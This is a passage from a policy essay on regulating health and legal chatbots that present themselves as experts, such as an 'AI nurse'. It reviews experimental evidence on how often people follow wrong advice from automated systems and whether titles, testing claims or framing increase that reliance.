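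If makers also had to prove what they advertise, this would be a fairly complete policy. A regulator could compare each claim with the evidence for it without deciding how many missed heart attacks are too many. Honest claims would help patients tell good products from bad ones. Regulators would have many products to check. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, of which 59 percent took on the role of a medical expert. As of September 2024, none had approval from the EU, US or Australian device regulators.

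A true claim can still lead people to stop checking. Suppose the hospital truthfully advertises that its AI nurse is right in 98 percent of conversations, which means it gives 2,000 wrong answers in 100,000 conversations. The advertisement would still be true if 100 of those 100,000 conversations were with patients having heart attacks and the nurse missed 20 of them.

Someone who favours policing claims could say that this advertisement misleads by omission and that the hospital should publish its figure for heart attacks. That would be an improvement. But suppose the hospital fixes the nurse and truthfully advertises that the nurse recognises 98 of every 100 heart attacks. Two in every 100 patients having heart attacks still get a wrong answer, and if the advertisement has persuaded their families not to argue with the nurse, better wording won't help them.

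A chatbot can persuade people through its manner as well as its claims. Digital Watch's *Yale expert warns against overtrusting AI health chatbots* reports a warning from Shaili Gupta, a clinician at Yale, about chatbots that are too competent, too cogent or too concrete. Gupta also thinks their use of "I" and "you" makes people more likely to treat them as authorities. A regulator can ask for proof that an AI system has a nursing licence, but it's hard to see what proof it could ask for when the impression of authority comes from pronouns.

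A ban on false titles also would not have changed Health Tracker's advice about chest pain. Roberts accepts that a chatbot marketed to laypeople as a substitute for legal guidance poses a different risk from a tool that a lawyer uses and supervises. That difference depends more on who will catch a mistake than on whether the marketing is true.

These arguments do not justify allowing false titles. Policing false claims of authority addresses deception, but whether that is enough depends on how much harm true claims cause.

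### Let users decide

Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group, a large American doctors' group, thinks governments should help patients use general chatbots. Pearl (2026), in *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients*, puts US deaths from misdiagnosis at 400,000 a year and deaths from poorly controlled chronic disease at half a million or more. He argues that caution would make sense if medicine were doing well and people could easily see a doctor at night. Because he thinks neither is true, he wants Congress and state governors to fund access to chatbots in homes, libraries and clinics, so that a parent whose child has a high fever at midnight, for example, doesn't have to guess what to do.

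Other writers share this diagnosis, though not necessarily the remedy. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) summarises a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that attributes patients' growing reliance on chatbots mainly to poor access to care, not simply to a preference for the technology. If so, taking the chatbot away would leave many of these patients still unable to get to a doctor.

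In *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI*, written for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, Londoño (2026) applies the argument to law as well as medicine. Londoño says that S7263 would do most harm to people on low incomes, who often go without professional help because they can't pay for it. People also use chatbots to work out whether they need a lawyer, or whether their lawyer is giving good advice. Those who overrate their own abilities did so with books and search engines too. Roberts, whose main complaint is about the bill's drafting, also expects the bill to do most harm to people who represent themselves in court.

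One argument is that adults may take risks with their own health and money. A separate argument is that bad advice should be compared with what people would otherwise have, which may be nothing. A man who would have stayed at home anyway has little to lose from the AI nurse and much to gain if it correctly tells him to call an ambulance. He could lose that chance if the hospital responded to a strict limit by withdrawing the nurse. The hospital could also meet a limit on missed heart attacks by having the nurse send almost everyone with chest pain to the emergency department, which would be a heavy burden on people with strained muscles.

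The access argument is much stronger against S7263 than against a stricter limit for products that claim authority. S7263 could expose a chatbot's owner to lawsuits even if the chatbot clearly says it is not a lawyer. With a limit tied to presentation, people without a doctor could keep using the plain chatbot. They would lose something only if the hospital withdrew its AI nurse or made it less useful, though that could still be a real loss because the nurse is linked to patient records and local care.

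The appeal to choice also has a weakness, which is that a patient can't choose sensibly without some idea of when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, and the name "nurse" may be most of what he has to go on. Pearl wants federal health agencies to teach people to ask follow-up questions and recognise when a problem is urgent, which suggests that many can't yet do this reliably. Pearl also relies on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models did as well as or better than two tools built for doctors. That is good evidence about the models, but it doesn't show how well a frightened parent would do with one.

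People who lack a doctor also have little protection when a chatbot fails them. They have nobody to give a second opinion, and Chua and colleagues observe that consumers bear almost all the risk of errors by general chatbots. People without a doctor may soon get government-branded AI advice. In 2025 the US agency that runs Medicare and the National Health Service in England both announced plans for AI assistants, and the English one is meant to give instant advice on non-urgent care. Patients with no alternative don't choose such an assistant in the way that someone who could see a doctor does.

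### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is moral. No experiment can settle whether a hospital may expose some patients to more harm in order to help a larger number who have no doctor. But much of it turns on six factual questions:

1. **How often do people follow wrong AI advice?** If they usually catch the errors, there is less need for a strict limit on any product, and leaving the decision to users looks much safer.
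2. **Do claims of expertise, testing or official backing make them follow it more?** If not, the argument from lost checks fails, though the one from the hospital's invitation to rely might survive.
3. **Which interface features increase reliance on wrong answers?** A confident tone may matter more than a title, in which case a rule about titles would miss most of the problem.
4. **Do warnings and added steps work?** If a short notice were enough to make patients check, the hospital could keep the name and add the notice.
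5. **When does extra reliance do harm?** Pearl's case depends on chatbots being better than whatever patients would do without them, including for emergencies.
6. **Can a regulator enforce a rule tied to presentation?** Health Tracker is a discouraging example. By Freyer and colleagues' account, existing law already covered the app, and it still reached the top 50 free health and fitness apps in the five largest EU countries.

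## How often people follow wrong AI advice

The plain chatbot in the chest pain example doesn't claim to be a nurse, but the man may follow its advice anyway. Measuring what a title or a hospital's logo adds requires first knowing how often people follow wrong advice from a system that has neither. Experimental results vary widely. In some experiments, people accept four out of five wrong answers, while in others, trained doctors discount sound advice because it comes from a computer.

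### Cockpits and clinics

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In the simulator experiment described earlier, students followed about two thirds of an automated aid's false prompts (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*).

According to Skitka's report for NASA, 23 percent of the students with the aid followed all six of its false prompts, and only one student ignored them all. On the 88 events where the aid gave correct advice, it raised the average number of right responses from about 72 to 83. On the 12 events where it did not, students with the aid got fewer than six right, while students without it got nearly all of them right.

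Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a similar mistake by pilots in simulated flights. The warning system falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine because of the message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

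The early figures in medicine are mostly lower. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, with a focus on health care. Where they could pool results, wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. This increase is relative, so doctors who would be wrong in 20 percent of cases without the system would be wrong in about 25 percent with its bad advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients got unnecessary drugs in 10 percent.

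A more recent experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

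### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

None of those systems could hold a conversation. The most direct measurement for a chatbot comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with a total of 1,372 people.

The researchers used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

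In the first experiment, participants who had the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. Once they had opened it, they adopted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. The later experiments varied the conditions:

| Condition | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
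| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In most of these rows, people told right answers from wrong ones only a little better than if they had accepted a fixed share of all answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's judgment with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator while still thinking about the problem. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot also made participants more confident (77 percent on average, against 65 percent for those without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

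The rates at which people followed the chatbot's wrong answers overstate how much damage it did, because many people would have given the same answers alone. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, so its errors lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone.

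That average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on those, its errors lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did open it. People adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they consulted, but by this estimate only about 27 of the 100 made them fail a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

People rejected wrong answers more often when they had an incentive to be accurate and got feedback. In the third experiment, some participants were paid 20 cents and given a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 percent for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. Because the same group got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their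 effects. The distinction matters in medicine, where a patient with chest pain has a strong incentive to get the answer right but may not learn that the chatbot was wrong until he is much sicker.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and even when people have an incentive to be accurate. This could be serious in a medical setting, because people who admit they don't know what is wrong with them have a reason to call someone who might know.

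### The same advice under an AI or a human label

Shaw and Nave had no comparison group that received the same wrong answers from a person. Their participants may have deferred to AI in particular, or they may have treated it like any confident adviser. Telling these apart requires an experiment that keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source.

Some experiments of this kind find that people give AI extra deference. In *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants played an interactive game with money at stake. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led them to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed other people. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real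 or computer-generated, with guidance that was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling the faces apart, but trust in humans made no such difference among those who believed it came from humans.

In the largest of these experiments, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half read that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so working out the fair mark took only simple arithmetic.

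When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI about 1.6 points. The gap between the two groups is about 14 percent before adjusting for differences between the teachers. After adjustment it is 0.30 points, or 22 percent, which is the paper's headline figure. When the mark was too lenient, teachers were off by about 1.9 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 if they thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

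Teachers left much of the error uncorrected under both labels. The original mark was three points off, and they typically removed about half of that or less. The AI label added at most about a tenth of the original error. No group marked the exercise without a suggested grade, so some teachers might have missed the fair mark anyway. Most of the uncorrected error was there without the AI label, which a regulator who reads only the 22 percent figure could miss.

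The teachers deferred to the AI grader even though they rated it well below the human one and were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that the effect appeared with harsh marks and not lenient ones because teachers read severity as a sign of competence in a machine. They attribute over half of the effect to the ability and responsibility that teachers saw in the AI. This explanation is less well supported than the main result. Teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have rated the graders in a way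 that justified those marks.

If the pattern held in medicine, it would be mildly reassuring about the man with chest pain. "It's probably a strained muscle" is comparable to a lenient verdict, and needless advice to go to hospital to a harsh one. The AI label did not make teachers more likely to accept lenient verdicts. But the pattern may not hold for him, because a frightened man may badly want to hear that he is fine, and a teacher correcting somebody else's exercise has no stake in the answer.

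#### When people prefer the human

Other label experiments find the opposite, mostly by asking people what they think of advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people short exchanges in which a patient asked a medical question and got a reply. Everyone saw the same replies, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. People rated the replies as less reliable and less empathetic whenever the label mentioned AI. In the second of the two studies, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, participants were also less willing to follow the advice. These differences were fairly small, around 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations on most measures.

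Reis and colleagues also let participants in the second study save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. The difference disappeared on this measure, with 19.3 percent saving the link to the doctors' service and 18.5 percent saving the link to the chatbot. Saving a link is very different from following advice, but it was the study's only measure based on behavior rather than ratings.

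In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, an experiment from June 2026, participants found advice more credible when it came from a licensed human nurse than when it came from AI. But the source mattered less than whether the advice matched what they expected, and they found surprising recommendations less credible, particularly when the risk was high. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent and less trustworthy if an advertisement or profile mentioned any kind of AI use, and were less willing to make an appointment.

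Reis and colleagues' study provides little evidence about dangerous mistakes, because a doctor had checked every reply for accuracy and the questions were about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. People who distrust AI may reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Since the study included no wrong answers, it can't measure how often that distrust would have protected anyone.

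### Doctors who discount AI

The strongest evidence that people do not generally over-rely on AI comes from doctors making diagnoses. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

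The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by less than was warranted, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also made a separate mistake by treating the AI's predictions as independent confirmation of their own judgment. Both assessments were based on the same X-ray, so when a faint shadow influenced both, the AI's prediction partly repeated what the radiologists had already concluded.

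This second mistake explains how people can give AI too little weight and still do worse with its help. Diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure of a case also did better with AI help, while those who were confident did worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly, most cases should go to a radiologist or the AI, not both.

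*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested how 372 family doctors in Denmark respond to an AI compared with a familiar tool. The doctors read six descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the chance of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. The study presented half of the results as dipstick urine tests, which these doctors use routinely, and half as an AI tool's predictions. Although the two were equally accurate, the doctors changed their estimates 41 percent less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

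Huang and colleagues told the doctors that either signal would correctly flag 80 percent of infections and correctly clear 60 percent of uninfected patients. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80 percent against 40), while a negative result is three times as likely in an uninfected patient as in an infected one (60 percent against 20), so a negative result is more informative. If a patient's chance of infection was 50 percent before the test, a positive result should raise it to about 67 percent and a negative result should lower it to 25 percent.

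Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded about correctly to positive AI results but too little to negative ones, as if both were equally informative. In the example, a doctor who did this after a negative result would put the patient's chance of infection at 33 percent instead of 25. As a result, doctors prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. The harm here came from relying too little on the AI, because patients got drugs that the evidence did not support.

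People who give AI advice too little weight may be overconfident in their own judgment rather than distrustful of computers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online underweighted AI predictions mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. People who check less but still trust their own opinion too much can lose the benefit of both the AI's advice and their own checking, which should worry supporters and opponents of a stricter standard alike.

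### Why the results differ

The two groups of experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Shaw and Nave counted how often people adopted answers that were certainly wrong. Huang and colleagues measured how far doctors moved towards AI predictions that were right more often than not. A person could give good predictions too little weight on average and still follow many of the bad ones, as some of the American radiologists probably did.

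The doctors also had years of training to weigh against the AI's advice, and the Danish doctors gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's result, which may have made them readier to defend that estimate. In the mammogram experiment, too, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did, though they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Experience with the task seems to help more than education in general. Among the Greek teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those most comfortable with technology showed the clearest deference to harsh AI marks, although the differences between subgroups were too uncertain to rely on.

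Medical training doesn't reliably protect people from following a chatbot's wrong advice either. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a leading language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. People may need to resist a written diagnosis differently from a probability shown beside an X-ray. Experiments on interface features give more direct evidence of how much the form of an answer matters.

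People often follow wrong advice even when they could easily check it. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges on the same screen, the teachers had a checklist, and anyone could test the ten-cent answer by adding up two prices, yet all three groups left many errors uncorrected. The patient at home is worse off because he has nothing comparable to check against, so he will presumably follow right and wrong answers at about the same rate. That rate will depend on how plausible the answer sounds and how much he trusts whoever gave it, so a title could have the most effect in his situation.

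Some of the difference arises because how much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. The pilots described one rule for shutting down an engine and followed another, the teachers deferred to a grader they thought little of, and the British participants rated the chatbot lower but saved its link about as often. This is a good reason to discount the survey results on AI-labelled advice, but not the results from the Danish and American doctors, whose diagnoses show the effect directly, even though they were diagnosing written cases rather than real patients.

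Familiarity could explain some of the Danish result. Doctors had used dipsticks for years, whereas the AI tool was hypothetical, and many complained that they didn't understand how it turned data into a prediction. By contrast, people who ask a chatbot for medical advice have chosen to consult it. Shaw and Nave's figures also cover only the occasions when someone chose to open the chat window. The two uptake rates could therefore both be accurate for the people they describe, because sceptics may avoid chatbots while everyone else accepts most of what they read.

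#### Laboratory errors and real ones

Experimenters need many errors to study, so they make their systems much worse than real products. About half of the answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were wrong, and so was half of the guidance in the experiment on faces. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in the Greek experiment every mark was wrong. By comparison, Hartford's chatbot failed in 8.5 percent of high-risk scenarios when testers were trying to make it fail.

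A high error rate in a laboratory study does not by itself inflate the uptake rate, the share of errors that people follow. At the same uptake rate, a system that makes a tenth as many errors would do a tenth of the damage. But the uptake rate may depend on how often the system errs. Someone who sees several mistakes in half an hour has a chance to grow suspicious, whereas someone whose chatbot has been right for a year does not. If so, people would follow a larger share of a more accurate product's errors than of a less accurate one's, and the laboratory figures would be too low.

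The simulator experiment offers weak evidence of this, since students followed most of the wrong directives from an aid that was nearly always right. But Shaw and Nave's participants followed even more of the wrong answers from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, perhaps because most of them never learned which answers were wrong. The two tasks are too different for this comparison to settle the question.

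Planted errors also differ from the ones AI systems make on their own. Shaw and Nave picked the wrong answers that people find most tempting, which would increase the share of people who followed them. The mistakes in the Greek experiment would have the opposite effect, because anyone who counted the ticks could easily spot them. A medical chatbot's real mistakes could be either tempting or easy to spot. None of these experiments followed patients who were using a real health chatbot about their own symptoms, so the 80 percent figure is not an estimate of how many wrong medical answers patients act on.

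Even a rough baseline changes the error limit for the AI nurse, though. The earlier invented example assumed that half of users would follow a wrong answer from the plain chatbot and nine in ten would follow one from the nurse. The nurse could therefore make only about 11 errors per 1,000 heart attacks to do no more harm than a chatbot that made 20. Suppose instead that eight in ten users already follow the plain chatbot, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Then the nurse could make 16 errors per 1,000 without doing more harm than the chatbot, even if every patient followed it. If people follow plain chatbots that often, all chatbots need strict limits, but a title can add less harm. If patients are more like the Danish doctors, a third of whom largely ignored the AI, a persuasive title could make a much bigger difference. A title could also lead people to consult an AI when they otherwise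 wouldn't have. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't consult it on nearly half of the puzzles.

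## Whether claims of expertise, testing or official backing increase reliance

Suppose a hospital renames its AI nurse "portal assistant" and changes nothing else. The new name could prevent harm only if it made patients more likely to question the AI's answers. A proper test would give people with real symptoms the same mix of right and wrong answers, vary only the AI's title, the claim that it has been tested or the hospital's logo, and count how many answers of each kind people acted on. Existing experiments each do part of this. In most of them, claims of authority changed behaviour slightly or not at all, though one small experiment found a clear effect.

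### Claims about testing

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an obscured military plane belonged to their own country or to an adversary. An adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, then identified the plane, and participants could keep or change their answer. In some rounds participants read that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and in others that it was still undergoing testing.

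Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. The claim of extensive testing raised that share by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 1.6 when it was human. With about 40,000 answers for each kind of adviser, even increases this small are unlikely to be due to chance.

These figures understate the effect, because people had a reason to change an answer only when the adviser disagreed with them. The advice was randomly set to be right or wrong, so it should have contradicted participants in about half of the rounds. If so, people changed their answers in roughly 46 percent of disagreements, and the testing claim added about 3.4 percentage points.

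An effect of that size would barely lower the AI nurse's error limit. If a testing claim raised the share of patients who follow wrong answers from 50 to 53.4 percent, the nurse could make about 19 errors per 1,000 heart attacks without doing more harm than a plain chatbot that made 20. The earlier limit of 11 assumed a rise to 90 percent, and this experiment gives no evidence of an effect that large.

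A hospital's claim could have a smaller or larger effect than Horowitz and Kahn measured. They compared extensive testing with unfinished testing, and mentioning unfinished testing works as a mild warning, so a testing claim might increase reliance less when compared with saying nothing about testing. But a hospital's advertising, login page and name together are much stronger than one sentence on a survey screen.

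Horowitz and Kahn don't report separately how often people switched after right and wrong advice, which is the most important figure for this debate. They do separate helpful switches from harmful ones when comparing people with different backgrounds in AI, but that comparison leaves out the testing claim. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of helpful switches rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Chance decided whether each adviser was right, so the "extensively tested" one was no more accurate than the other, and any extra trust in it was undeserved.

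The effect of the claim also varied with people's trust in AI and their skill at the task. The claim made little difference to participants with below-average trust, but those with above-average trust were noticeably more willing to follow the tested AI. Participants with a perfect score in the practice rounds switched about 20 percent of the time for the tested AI and 16 percent for the untested one, while those with low scores switched at about the same rate for both.

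One explanation is that people who could do the task used the description to decide whether the AI was worth listening to, while people who were struggling accepted its help however it was described. A patient who can't tell a strained muscle from a heart attack is more like the second group. He might follow the AI nurse and the plain chatbot equally often because he has no opinion of his own.

Training may change how people use advice, however that advice is described. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets' trust in the AI was better calibrated. Cadets receive instruction in AI and military decision-making, but the researchers say they cannot prove that this made the difference. The survey was voluntary, and fewer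 than half of the cadets contacted completed it, so more careful cadets may have been more likely to take part.

### What people assume when nobody makes a claim

A testing claim may add little because people already expect AI to be fairly good. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured that expectation in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. The 545 American participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, saw an AI's guesses and chose whether to switch. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Only some participants learned its accuracy before choosing.

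| AI's accuracy | Switched when accuracy was hidden | Switched when accuracy was disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

Without the accuracy figure, people relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best. On average, they assumed that the AI they were using was right about three times in five. Seeing the figure hardly changed the behaviour of people using the best AI, because it was close to what they had assumed. People using the two weaker AIs learned that they had overestimated the AI's accuracy, and they switched to its answers less often.

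Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protects people from poor advisers. When the worst AI's accuracy was hidden, people lost five percentage points of accuracy, falling from about 31 percent right on their own to 26 percent with its advice. Disclosure prevented that loss, but the group that saw the figure had started lower and finished at almost the same level, 25 percent. The drop in switching is therefore stronger evidence for their conclusion than the accuracy result.

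In general, a claim should change reliance when it differs from what people would have assumed anyway. Calling a chatbot a "nurse" adds little to patients' reliance if they already think that any chatbot knows a lot of medicine, but it could add a great deal if they expect a hospital's website to offer only appointment times. A company can therefore also benefit from trust it never asked for, which supports the case for holding the plain chatbot to the same limit.

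However, all the accuracy figures in this experiment were true. Telling participants that the worst AI was right 90 percent of the time would have more closely resembled an unjustified claim of authority, but the experiment did not test this. People who relied less on an AI after learning that it was poor might well rely on it more if told it was excellent.

People might also learn to rely on a system through experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. A patient who has had months of good answers from an AI nurse has a better reason to trust it than its name, and renaming it by then may do little to reduce that trust.

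#### Forgiving errors

A claim of competence might also affect what people do after they discover a mistake. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports a University at Buffalo experiment with more than 300 working adults. Participants read about workplace situations in which people relied on an AI, which was described to some participants as highly competent and to others in neutral terms. Participants then learned that the AI had made no errors, minor errors or major ones.

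The flattering description raised trust and willingness to rely on the AI, and made people more forgiving of minor errors. After a major error, trust fell sharply regardless of how the researchers had described the AI. Manne gives no figures for the size of these effects, and the participants reacted to imagined situations.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring for a hospital worried about its reputation, but less so for its patients. The researchers told participants about the errors, whereas a major error in medicine may harm a patient before it reduces anyone's trust. If patients forgive minor errors by an AI nurse more readily than by a plain chatbot, they could also miss early signs that the AI nurse is unreliable.

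### Calling a chatbot a nurse

The experiment that most closely tested the hospital's choice of name found no benefit from it. In July 2025, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* assigned 1,502 American adults to read advice from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. It described the AI nurse as a custom system trained on medical data to simulate a health professional, and ChatGPT as a general product not built for clinical use. Each participant read three conversations with fictional patients, one of whom had chest discomfort and wanted to know whether to go to the emergency room.

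On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the AI nurse's advice at 3.13 on average and ChatGPT's at 3.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .68). When they rated on a four-point scale whether the patient should take the advice, the AI nurse scored 3.20 and ChatGPT 3.22. They also didn't rate the AI nurse as more competent.

This null result is fairly informative. Participants rated the human nurse's advice higher, at 3.53, so the scale could detect a difference. The researchers also removed anyone who couldn't say where the advice had come from, so the result can't be explained by people not noticing the title. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the AI nurse's true advantage in credibility is unlikely to exceed 0.05 points.

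One version of the reply to the patient with chest discomfort sent the patient to emergency care. The other recommended treating acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. This second reply had the same reassuring message as the strained-muscle answer. Participants doubted it more, but the AI nurse's title did not clearly reduce their doubt.

Unlike the strained-muscle answer, the acid reflux advice was correct, as was all the other advice in the experiment. The results therefore can't show whether people are more likely to accept bad advice from an AI nurse. Participants were also judging advice to a stranger, so their own health wasn't at stake. Someone with chest pain may give more weight to the word "nurse" than someone filling in a survey.

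Comparing an AI nurse with ChatGPT also changes how familiar the product is, because ChatGPT is a well-known brand and participants had never heard of the AI nurse. The title could have raised the AI nurse's credibility by about as much as its unfamiliarity lowered it. The researchers suggest this explanation, and add that people may already consider general chatbots competent in medicine. A cleaner experiment would present one unfamiliar chatbot with and without the title. No hospital backed the AI nurse, so the experiment tested claimed expertise without institutional backing.

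Participants who were more skeptical of conventional medicine did seem to respond to the title. The researchers asked people whether they understood their health better than most doctors and whether home remedies were often better than prescriptions. Those who scored higher on these and similar questions rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but there was no such pattern for ChatGPT. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings, and it came from an exploratory analysis. But if it holds up, a medical title is most persuasive to people who are also among the least likely to check the AI's advice with a doctor.

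### Machines, tools and companions

A company can also present a chatbot as a companion, for example, without claiming that it has any expertise. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 American adults either one of three short videos or no video. The videos presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the researchers made them as similar as they could in other respects.

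People who saw the companion video were more inclined to think that language models could have mental capacities such as intentions and memory. Their average rating across 40 capacities was 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video. Although these participants saw the models as more like people, they did not trust the models' answers more. Trust was highest among those who saw the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest among those who saw the companion video, at 4.31.

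Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested behaviour with a new group of 604 people. After the videos, participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a response to each from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half, including some of the correct ones, contained contradictions. One response included both the claim that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that diving there was completely banned.

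The companion video again changed beliefs, but none of the videos clearly changed how often people agreed with Theta overall. People gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 percent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 percent after the machine video, 74.4 percent after the tool video and 75.8 percent with no video. The margins of error are about five points either way, so a modest effect is still possible.

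The machine video did make people more cautious about responses that contradicted themselves. Those who watched it agreed with 57 percent of these responses, compared with 62 percent across all groups. But participants in general were no better than chance at rejecting Theta's errors, agreeing with about 80 percent of its wrong answers and 71 percent of its right ones. Noticing contradictions is useful, but it wouldn't help a patient whose chatbot gives a wrong but coherent answer.

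This evidence is only indirectly relevant to claims of authority. None of the videos presented Theta as an expert. They discussed language models in general, whereas a hospital makes claims about a specific product. The questions were also trivia. The results count more against the idea that humanlike presentation automatically makes people more obedient than against the idea that a professional title does.

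### The reputation of the maker

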